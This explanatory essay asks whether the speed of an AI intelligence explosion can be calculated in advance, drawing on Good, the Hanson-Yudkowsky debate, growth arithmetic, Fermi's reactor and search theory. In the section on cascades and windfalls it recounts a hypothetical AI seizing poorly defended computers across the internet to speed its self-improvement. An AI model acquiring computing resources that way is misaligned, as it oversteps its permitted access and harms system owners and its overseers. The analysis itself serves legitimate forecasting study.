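# Can the speed of an intelligence explosion be calculated in advance?

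## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion has to predict

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and if this loop runs fast enough, advances that would have taken years arrive within months. How fast this would go, and whether anyone can work that out beforehand, are separate questions from whether it will happen. They matter to people who have to prepare, such as a government that needs two years to set up an inspectorate and has to know whether it will have enough time.

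AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems carried out 1% of its research and development on their own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the 26% figure among its evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the company for eleven weeks and estimated that it now improves its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents at the company put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, while people still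 set the research priorities.

### Good's argument and the loop behind it

Most of the literature starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

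Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that the design process repeats. A first system builds a second, which is better at design and builds a third, and so on. Ord follows recent usage in calling this recursive self-improvement.

Repeated improvement alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the second system scores 10 points higher than the first on some scale of ability, and the third 5 points higher than the second, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's premises also fit a case where the gains stay large but each system takes twice as long to build as the one before. To calculate a speed from the argument, one also needs to know how big the improvement is in every round and how long it takes to find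 and build.

In the current version of the argument, as Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce. The larger workforce builds systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. This process does not require a machine that is better than every human at every task. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better model can start working on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

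Feedback loops like this already exist. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for example, but people don't call this an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research may differ in how much of the work machines would take over. If machines do half of a job and become infinitely fast at it, the whole job goes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. As the human share shrinks towards zero, that limit rises without bound. Other limits remain: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more.

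### Start, speed, ceiling, and the single problem

"When will the intelligence explosion happen, and how big will it be?" runs together several forecasts that can succeed or fail separately.

One thing a forecast has to predict is when the explosion will start. In his 1965 paper, as quoted on the quotation site organism.earth, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". Nobody did. This counts against Good's timing but not against the argument about the loop, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists.

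Forecasters who agree on all the facts could still give start dates years apart, because they may also define the start differently. Ord counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if humans do almost all of the work, and by that standard it began some time ago. Chan and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration. They judge that productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger one, and they concede in a note that the event is "tricky" to pin down precisely.

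Speed has to be predicted separately. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if AI research continues to yield the returns seen in the historical data and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This forecast gives no calendar date because it counts from full automation, whenever that comes. Someone could be right about the year and a half and still be wrong by a decade about when full automation arrives.

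A forecast also has to predict where growth will level off. Progress in AI must eventually run into computational and physical limits, and nobody knows how far off they are. Ord illustrates the difficulty with an S-curve. A population of animals, for example, grows exponentially at first and levels off when its habitat fills up. The equation for such a curve includes a crowding term from the beginning, but the term starts out so small that the early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from growth without a limit. A forecaster can therefore measure the early slope very well and learn next to nothing about the height of the plateau. The loop might stall after a fourfold improvement or continue through many factors of ten.

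Finally, a forecast may concern a single problem, such as how long AI will need to cure a particular disease or prove a particular theorem. Knowing that research in general will speed up is not enough to answer such a question. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems that are superhuman in every domain might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. Even when a problem requires only thought, the average pace of research is a poor guide to how long it will take, since some problems are solved in an afternoon and others that look similar take centuries.

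However, the speed of the loop depends on how long single problems take to solve, because in each round someone or something has to find the design of the next system. Anyone who forecasts the speed therefore assumes something about how long such searches take, at least on average. The average may be predictable even when the single case is not, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

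### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters usually state speed as a doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double. It carries the same information as a growth rate. Something that grows by 10% a month doubles in a little over seven months; at 20% a month it doubles in just under four. For growth that compounds continuously the relation is exact:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate ≈ 0.69 ÷ growth rate

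so a tenfold rise in the growth rate cuts the doubling time to a tenth.

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, so that each doubling takes the same amount of time. Such growth can be very fast, and in everyday speech "exponential" often means only that, which causes confusion here. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years of AI as rapid but largely steady progress. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a break from that pattern, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

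Their worked example tracks software quality, which growth models usually measure by how much less computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of ability. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress, and calculate that under full automation each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with a constant doubling time and with an invented case in which each doubling takes 30% longer than the last.

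| Growth since the start | Constant: every doubling takes 4.5 months | Shrinking: each takes 76% as long as the last | Lengthening: each takes 30% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 8-fold | 13.5 months | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| 64-fold | 27 months | 15 months | 57 months |
| 512-fold | 40.5 months | 17 months | 144 months |

The first row is the same in all three cases. After three doublings, the constant and shrinking cases are only three months apart, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. After nine doublings, the elapsed time is about a year and a half in the shrinking case, more than three years in the constant case and about twelve years in the third. In the shrinking case, the tenth doubling would take less than two weeks.

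The doubling times in that column also add up to only 18.75 months, even if the doublings never stop, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The arithmetic probably stops describing the world before that date, which again raises the question of the ceiling.

A forecast must also name the quantity that is doubling, or nobody can check it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The 4.5-month figure is the doubling time for software quality. These numbers are consistent because they measure different things, and neither measures intelligence. Ord points out that models in which computational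 efficiency grows are, strictly speaking, models of an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of AI worker needs less computing power and so more copies can run. A system that needs 512 times less computing power is not 512 times more intelligent.

A forecast of an intelligence explosion can be qualitative or quantitative. A qualitative forecast gives the direction or kind of outcome, such as "progress will accelerate", without rates or dates. A quantitative forecast gives a rate, a duration, a date, or a probability distribution over any of these. Good's paper contains both kinds. Its claim that an explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine is qualitative, and its claim about the twentieth century is barely quantitative.

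The forecast "doubling times will shrink" is true whether each doubling takes 99% as long as the last or half as long. By the table's arithmetic, nine doublings starting from 4.5 months take about 39 months in the first case and 9 months in the second. The government that needs two years to set up its inspectorate would be in time in the first case and far too late in the second, and it can't tell from the qualitative forecast which to expect.

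### Searching a space that nobody has mapped

I. J. Good gave a rough date for the first ultraintelligent machine, but he was more reserved about the machines after it. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all of them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is a problem for anyone trying to forecast the speed of an intelligence explosion, because the speed depends on how quickly the machines find those principles.

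A solution space is the set of all candidate solutions or designs, together with how good each one is and how the good ones are arranged. A search process is how a person, evolution or an AI looks through these candidates.

A home baker wants a loaf as good as the one from the shop. The recipe has six quantities to set (water, salt, yeast, rising time, oven temperature, and baking time), each with ten possible settings, so the solution space contains a million recipes. The baker's whole search process is to bake one loaf a day, try all ten settings of one quantity while leaving the rest alone, keep the best, and move on to the next quantity.

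If the best amount of salt is the same at any oven temperature, and likewise for everything else in the recipe, the baker needs at most sixty loaves, or about two months. If only one exact combination works and every other recipe gives an equally bad loaf, tasting doesn't help the baker choose what to try next. The baker then has to go through the recipes until the right one turns up, which would take about 1,400 years on average. And if no recipe in that oven can match the shop's loaf, the search never ends. The baker, the method and the number of recipes are the same in all three cases, so the difference in time comes only from how the good loaves are distributed among the recipes.

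In AI research, the candidates are designs for AI systems, including their architecture, training methods and data. Researchers and, increasingly, AI agents propose changes, run experiments and keep what works. This search is harder to forecast than the baker's in two ways. Nobody can list the candidates, so there is no known total like the baker's million recipes. The searcher also changes during the search, because each improved system helps look for the next one. Doubling times shrink if the searcher improves faster than further improvements become harder to find, and lengthen otherwise. A laboratory can measure a good deal about the searcher, for instance by timing its agents on research tasks. It can't directly measure how hard the remaining improvements are to find, because that depends on designs nobody has tried yet.

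Those who think we can calculate the speed from how the searcher works, without knowing what the space contains, usually treat the research already done as a sample of the space. They assume that the unexplored part will get harder at about the rate the explored part did. Chan and colleagues derive their 76% this way, from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Similarly, after forty loaves, each batch better than the last, the baker can reasonably expect the forty-first to be good too. But the baker would also see steady improvement shortly before reaching the best that the oven can do.

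## Deciding whether a number is possible: the case for predicting only the direction

Before choosing a method, a forecaster has to decide whether to give a number at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against giving one in several texts between 2005 and 2013. He expected a fast intelligence explosion, but he thought that anyone who gave a rate or date for it was claiming knowledge that nobody had. His usual opponent, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, thought that the record of past growth supports rough estimates.

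### Past cases and the date of arrival

In October 2005 the two argued on a mailing list about the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI for this method to work. He said it works when the past cases are close to independent draws from one distribution. For example, a team writing a new school curriculum can find out how long the last dozen teams took, without arguing about which cases count. For AI, the forecaster has to invent the set of comparable cases, usually with an answer already in mind.

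Hanson proposed a reference class made up of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before. One could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what these data would show when he picked the category, and could instead have picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that no list of such predictions exists, so whoever compiles one will tend to remember the hits or the misses, depending on their thesis. He concluded that anyone who tried to put a quantitative date on AI was "just... plain... screwed."

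His complaint about hand-picked comparisons is fair, but it applies more widely than he allowed. Hanson had already pointed out that a determined person can bias any analysis, and someone who reasons from causes also chooses which causes to consider. The exchange was also about when AI would arrive, and a forecaster could give up on predicting that date and still hope to calculate how fast things would move afterwards. Yudkowsky considered that possibility three years later.

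### The weak inside view

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from November and December 2008 in which the later argument took place. In one post, Yudkowsky recalls that Hanson suggested, during a conversation in Oxford, comparing Yudkowsky's theory with observed growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, because he had never thought his theory ought to produce numbers. When he was younger, he had extrapolated Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when a computer would match a human brain. He gave this up when he saw that the amount of hardware needed depends on how good the software is. He admits that he found part of his argument against numbers after he had stopped using them.

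Yudkowsky sorts forecasting problems by what the forecaster has to go on. Engineers know the parts of a moon rocket so precisely that they can calculate its path before anyone has flown it. He calls this the strong inside view. For a kitchen renovation, he accepts the outside view, which predicts from the experience of the many people who have renovated kitchens. Their experience is a better guide than the plan, which is always too hopeful. He thinks both methods fail for an intelligence explosion, because it would be new and would change the causes that drove earlier progress. That leaves the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where nearly all the considerations point the same way.

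Yudkowsky predicts only the direction of change for Moore's law. Human engineers produce that trend, so it should change if minds that think a million times faster take over their work. (The point resembles the Lucas critique in economics, which a later section covers.) He is sure that chips would then improve faster, and says he would be indignant if they improved more slowly. But he predicts only a speedup at some point, not a specific change such as a halved doubling time. He also does not say whether growth would still be exponential or would shoot up to the limits of physics and stop.

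He suspected, but did not try to prove, that the same holds for single problems. Even if he understood intelligence and the search process perfectly, he was not sure he could say how long an AI would take to solve one, because that "might just rest on features of an unexplored solution space" that he could not guess.

The weak inside view has almost no track record. Yudkowsky himself could not think of a case where it had competed with a simple extrapolation. His example is also very easy, because a million-fold speed-up is so large that the predicted direction would be right despite almost any other mistake. METR estimates that the present speed-up at Anthropic is about twofold. Harder problems or a shortage of computing power could cancel a gain of that size, so even the direction is debatable.

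### Cascades, insights and windfalls

Yudkowsky's case against predicting a number rests mostly on the claim that a self-improving AI would grow unevenly, for several largely unrelated reasons.

One reason to predict only the direction is that some improvements make others possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this a cascade and gives farming as an example. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Human evolution may also have been a cascade, in which a better grasp of other people's minds led to language and language led to politics, though he offers this order as a guess. From a distance, a cascade looks like a sudden jump even if the search for improvements never sped up. Forecasters can't see the steps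 ahead, and Yudkowsky thought it very hard to predict which inventions would set off a cascade.

Insights also make progress uneven. Yudkowsky uses the word to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Once Newton had calculus, a large part of physics became easier at once. The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, was a similar advance in evolution, since it can make far more kinds of protein than it did when it first appeared. One insight can follow another, but repeating Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful. Past insights are therefore little help in predicting the size or date of the next one. Yudkowsky expected a particularly large jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

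An AI can also gain resources all at once. In the post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many legally. If it gets 10,000 times as much computing power but uses it so badly that it works only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its program also runs on the larger network. Nobody would have predicted this speedup from the AI's earlier rate of progress.

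Finally, improvements may be easy to find in some long stretches of the solution space and scarce in others. Progress would then speed up and slow down even if the search process never changed.

None of this makes a forecast hopeless. House prices and harvests are uneven too, and people forecast them with some success. Yudkowsky's further claim is that feedback magnifies the unevenness. He explains feedback with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received grows in a straight line:

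y = mt

If the owner buys more bonds with it, the growth depends on how much there already is:

dy/dt = my

and y grows exponentially. An AI that uses its improvements to look for further improvements is in the position of the owner who reinvests.

Small errors do grow, as Yudkowsky says. Suppose the true growth rate m is 10% higher than a forecaster assumes. Without reinvestment, the total is always 10% above the forecast. With reinvestment, there will have been eleven doublings by the time the forecaster expects ten, so the total is twice the forecast. By the time the forecaster expects twenty doublings, it is four times the forecast.

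But this holds only for forecasts of how far growth will have got by a certain day. With the same mistake, a forecast of how long growth takes to reach a certain level is off by about 9%, with or without reinvestment. A government that wants to know whether it has two years would be happy with that error. So compounding alone does not rule out a useful calculation of the speed. The calculation fails if an irregularity changes the growth rate by a large factor, as the windfall of computers does, or if a tiny change determines whether growth continues at all.

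### Why Fermi could calculate

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor as his example of both such a tipping point and a calculation that worked. He takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

In late 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court beneath the University of Chicago's Stagg Field. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some leave the pile, and others hit more uranium atoms and split them. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that one splitting causes. If it is below 1, the neutron count levels off, but if it is above 1, the count keeps growing. Each extra layer raises the factor because neutrons meet more uranium on their way out. Fermi had calculated that the factor would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. While the team added layer 57, control rods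 wrapped in cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down.

On 2 December the team pulled out all the rods but one. At 10:37 a.m. Fermi ordered the last rod about halfway out. The counters clicked faster and a pen began to climb on a roll of graph paper. Fermi pointed to a spot on the paper and said the line would level off there, and a few minutes later it did. The team drew the rod out another foot, then six inches, then six more, and each time the line rose and flattened. At 11:30 an automatic safety device triggered too early and sent an emergency rod crashing into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

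They started again at two. At 3:25 Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the line would "not level off." The clicks ran together into a roar. The team switched to a chart recorder and had to change its scale repeatedly. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, so after fourteen doublings it had grown about 16,000 times.

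The multiplication factor was 1.0006. At 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in all, and the graph would have levelled off again. A difference of about a tenth of one per cent separated a plateau from unlimited growth. Someone who had only watched the graph that morning would have seen it level off every time and expected the same in the afternoon.

Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the fragments of a split atom decay further. Without these late neutrons the multiplication factor was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they allowed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. At 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either case, but the average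 round lasts about a tenth of a second with the late neutrons and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them. To calculate the speed, Fermi needed the average length of a round, called the generation time, as well as the multiplication factor.

He could know both because every round was the same event. Physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite, and the next neutron would behave like the earlier ones. Discoveries do not repeat like this. A programmer who has improved a line of code gains nothing from making the same improvement again. There is also no obvious unit for adding up discoveries. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI, unlike the pile, would not grow smoothly at a rate one could calculate in advance.

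Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, however, that if improvements set off further improvements regularly enough, one could ignore the details and ask for the AI's average multiplication factor. Economists and growth modellers do more or less that. The 76% that Chan and colleagues estimate, for example, depends only on the average holding. Yudkowsky's points about cascades and insights are reasons to doubt that it will hold, but they do not show that it will fail. Growth models like those Ord examines also have tipping points, so a small error in the average can matter a great deal, as a later section explains.

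A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* thought Fermi was a poor example for this argument, because Fermi trusted a model and made an exact prediction, while Yudkowsky was warning Hanson not to trust his. In this reader's view, Hanson was the one who resembled Fermi. Another reader answered that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a handful of historical events. The second reader seems right about Hanson, but added that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either. Fermi had also checked his understanding all morning by predicting where the neutron readings would level off, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a comparable test.

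### The keyhole

Yudkowsky predicted the direction but also made a broad quantitative forecast. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he wrote that by a fast rise he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He needed an argument for that timescale.

He argues that natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed roughly constant while they produced science and technology, which grew exponentially or a little faster. An AI that can redesign itself can use its discoveries to improve the mind that makes them. For example, if it finds a better method for storing memories, it can use that method in its own memory and continue the search with a better mind.

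Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to die out or to explode. In one of his examples of a loop that died out, a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, optimises its own code but speeds up only once, by perhaps 50%. In another, EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress. For growth to continue at a pace comfortable for humans, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this passing through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought it very unlikely.

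Phil Goetz, who commented on these posts, saw a contradiction. He argued that someone who thinks nobody can predict the quantities should say "I don't know what will happen", and cannot also claim that the explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months.

Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. It is hard to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, but much easier to estimate the size of the small region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he could not trace the path of an AI's growth, but he could see that the human timescale was a small target.

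Yudkowsky is right that one can give a probability without predicting a path. But to get a probability from the size of a target, one also needs some idea of how the possible paths are spread around it. For an asteroid, astronomers calculate this spread from measured positions, known measurement errors and the law of gravity. Nobody has measured a spread of possible growth laws for AI, so Yudkowsky had to base his on something other than measurement.

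A few days later, in the post "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", Yudkowsky compared people who expect AI to develop over years to a man who puts his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he either wins or he doesn't. The man treats winning as half of the possibilities when it is one combination among millions. Yudkowsky thought the people expecting years made a similar mistake. He considered a scale from the Planck time, an extremely short interval in physics, to the age of the universe, with equal room for every factor of ten. The speeds at which humans live have no special place on that scale. For an AI on processors that run at two billion cycles a second, he expected an explosion to take either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps (less than about six days) or more than 10¹⁹ (more than about 158 years). He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

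So the reply to Goetz does use a probability measure, and the answer depends heavily on which measure is chosen. The table shows how much probability falls in each range if one simply spreads it evenly over a scale.

| How the probability is spread | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly per factor of ten, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
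| Evenly per factor of ten, from one second to 10,000 years | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| Evenly per factor of ten, from one hour to 1,000 years | 31% | 58% | 12% |
| Evenly per year, from zero to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 16% | 84% |

Every row could plausibly be described as a statement of ignorance, yet the keyhole is narrow in the top row and the most likely outcome in the third. Most of the 80% in the top row comes from durations shorter than one processor cycle, in which no AI on that hardware could do anything. Goetz's objection therefore succeeds against the part of the argument that relies on ignorance alone.

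Yudkowsky also had evidence that does not depend on the choice of scale. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size. He argued that if better minds became rapidly harder to find on the way to human intelligence, the later steps should have taken much longer or required much larger brains. This counts against the idea that self-improvement must stall near the human level, although evolution is a very different search process from AI research.

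The evidence supports a claim about the shape of the growth but provides much less information about its timing. If the first doubling takes a year and every later one takes 1% less time than the one before, growth keeps accelerating and counts as an explosion. Yet the first thousandfold increase takes about nine and a half years, which leaves people ample time to react.

Goetz also argued that the AI starts out on the human timescale, because humans build it, improve it for years and supply its hardware. His doubts were only about the first year or decade. This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2008. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, still under human supervision, which fits his picture of a gradual start. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who also expected humans to push the AI along until it could improve itself and was talking about what happens after that.

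### Growth curves instead of a verdict

By 2013 Yudkowsky had become more interested in models. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats an intelligence explosion as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI adds to its ability to think when it uses that ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

He sketches three answers, using the pile's multiplication factor as a metaphor. If the factor is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many searches need exponentially more work for each equal step of progress, so returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work. An AI that put in a million units of work would then get back 6, and adding those 6 to the next investment would raise the return by about three millionths of a unit. If the factor is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy is already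 full of clever people who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would add to this and gradually raise the growth rate. If the factor is far above 1 and the rounds are very short, for instance because the AI rewrites its own software and does not have to wait for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

The historical evidence is mixed. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain equal steps in playing strength, but chess software has improved a great deal. The report gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law governs the returns on thinking. Hardware, algorithms, population and brain size each have their own curve, and a good model should fit all of them at once.

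He also notes that most of these processes were fairly regular while they lasted, and he warns that people who call everything unknowable may be predicting less well than they could. This is a clear change of emphasis from "Hard Takeoff", which seemed to treat the irregularities as decisive.

The report proposes three steps. Researchers would first turn each existing opinion into explicit growth curves and state which past observations rule out which curves. They would then put these into one common model to show which assumptions lead to which outcome. In the third and most ambitious step, they would define a range of possible growth laws wide enough to contain something like the truth, give simpler laws more weight, and update on the historical record by Bayes' rule. Sampling from the updated distribution would give a probability distribution for any quantity of interest. They would also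 change parts of the model to see how much the answers move.

This would largely answer Goetz, because it would make explicit the measure over growth laws hidden in the keyhole argument and let others criticize it. But Yudkowsky expected even the finished model to give mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions. He expected one answer to be that AI would undergo an intelligence explosion. He compared the model's likely precision with that of macroeconomics, where formal models have not ended the arguments.

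Yudkowsky was most pessimistic about predicting when an intelligence explosion would start. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used Moore's law to predict when computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. They did so in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argues that even if we know the hardware trend, we don't know how much hardware is enough, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number." He also thought we were unlikely to get strong data on what an AI project looks like just before it takes off, or on whether having cleverer researchers helps more than having a thousand times the computing power.

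He had more hope of answering questions about the shape of the curve. One was how steep self-improvement would be near the human level, which determines whether the world would have any time to react once such an AI exists. Another was whether early growth would be smooth or jerky. If it is smooth, a system that is improving slowly is less likely to speed up without warning.

He could sometimes set limits on a value without finding it, as with how capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion. For the lower limit, repeatedly optimising a compiler has not been enough. For the upper limit, he imagines an AI as good as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, and exploring computer science further than people ever have. If that AI cannot build something better than itself, he reasons, then humans can't either. His own median estimate lay between these limits,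 and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

The report also concedes that a person who says "I don't know" still has probabilities. Yudkowsky writes that his own ignorance about the date corresponds to a broad distribution over decades. He was trying at the time to work out why his median differed by forty-five years from that of Carl Shulman, a contributor to the 2008 debate. A government that decides not to hurry with its inspectorate is betting that the explosion will leave it enough time, even if it never writes down the odds.

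For quantities that nobody can pin down, Yudkowsky advises preparing for several outcomes and distrusting any plan that works only near one convenient value. If the uncertainty covers many factors of ten, he argues, the truth is unlikely to lie within a factor of three of that value. How unlikely depends on the range of possible values. For a value of two years, "within a factor of three" means between eight months and six years. The probability of that is about 14% if every factor of ten from an hour to a thousand years is equally likely, and less than 2% if the range runs from the Planck time to the age of the universe.

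## Whether knowing the search method tells you how long the search takes

Yudkowsky suspected that a person could understand a search process perfectly and still not know how long it would take to solve a particular problem. Computer science is a good place to test this because the search process there is a program that anyone can read line by line.

### Counting the solutions

The simplest method is blind search. It tries candidates in random order, never tries the same one twice, and stops at the first solution. If K of the N candidates are solutions, the expected number of trials is

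(N + 1) ÷ (K + 1)

The formula follows from lining up all the candidates in the order the search will try them. The K solutions divide the N − K failures into K + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first solution and the one after the last. In a random order, all the stretches have the same average length, (N − K) ÷ (K + 1). The search goes through the first stretch and succeeds on the next trial, so the average number of trials is (N − K) ÷ (K + 1) + 1, which equals (N + 1) ÷ (K + 1). For example, if three of the eleven keys on a ring open a door, finding one that works takes three tries on average.

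Blind search through a billion candidates needs about 500 million trials on average if there is one solution, and about 1,000 if there are a million. At one trial a second, the first search takes about 16 years and the second about 17 minutes. A forecaster who knows the search method and the number of candidates still can't calculate the search time without knowing K, the number of solutions.

Suppose the forecaster thinks K is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million. If K is 1,000, the middle value, the search takes about a million trials on average. The average over all seven values is about 86 million, because the search takes so long when there are few solutions. After ten million failed trials, which cover 1% of the candidates, the forecaster can practically rule out a K of 1,000 or more, and the expected number of further trials roughly triples to about 250 million.

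The formula also covers methods cleverer than blind search. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state it as an average over all problems with K solutions, for any method that learns about candidates only by trying them and never repeats one. A clever method does better than the formula only if the solutions lie in a pattern it can use.

### Trying every program

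Instead of trying solutions directly, one can search for a program that produces a solution. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a method that does this for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they put out. A program that is *l* bits long gets a fraction 2^−*l* of the computing time, so a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth. If some program of length *l* solves the problem, Levin search will have a solution within

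2^*l* × (running time of that program + time to check its answer)

The limit holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the lowest total determines the longest the search can take, even if nobody knows that program beforehand.

Suppose the best program takes a millisecond to run and check. If it is 30 bits long, Levin search takes at most about 12 days. If it is 50 bits long, the limit is about 36,000 years. An error of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, changes the limit by a factor of about a million. The search may finish well before the limit, but a forecaster usually can't tell the length of the shortest suitable program until someone has found one.

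Hutter's own algorithm avoids this factor. Apart from some overheads, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. The worst overhead is a fixed delay while the algorithm goes through possible proofs, and Hutter's bound on this delay more than doubles with each extra bit in the proof. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous". A forecaster therefore can't use the factor-of-five guarantee to estimate how many years the search would take.

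Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this theory to AI agents that use language models. A trained system can build a solution out of methods it has already learned instead of starting from nothing. They prove that training can speed up the search by at most a factor of 2^*I*, where *I* is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. If they share 20 bits, the search could be up to about a million times faster.

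This explains how learning can save so much time, but the forecaster has to know the overlap instead of the program length. Nobody can measure the overlap for an open mathematical problem before the proof exists. Achille and Soatto point out that a system with enough computing power can solve checkable problems by brute force, without learning anything useful for later ones. A benchmark score that ignores time is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly the system will solve the next problem.

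### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

No search method is fast on every problem, so a forecaster cannot tell how long a search will take from the method alone. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems on a finite set of candidates. A problem here is any way of giving scores to the candidates. Performance depends only on which scores the search has found after a given number of different trials, not on computing time.

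Averaged over all possible problems, a search that always moves towards worse candidates finds a good one as quickly as a search that moves towards better ones. Suppose there are four candidates, each either good or bad, which makes sixteen possible problems. If a search tries the first candidate and finds that it is good, eight of the sixteen problems fit this result. The second candidate is good in four of them and bad in the other four, and the same is true of the third and the fourth. The result therefore doesn't help predict which candidate to try next.

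Wolpert and Macready conclude that, without assumptions about the problem, a search's past progress is no basis for predicting its future progress. The unexplored part of a space may well resemble the explored part, but this doesn't follow from past progress.

The usual objection is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the set of all possible problems as enormous and full of unnatural cases that would never come up in practice. In most of them, similar candidates have unrelated scores, so adding a gram of salt to an excellent bread recipe could ruin the loaf.

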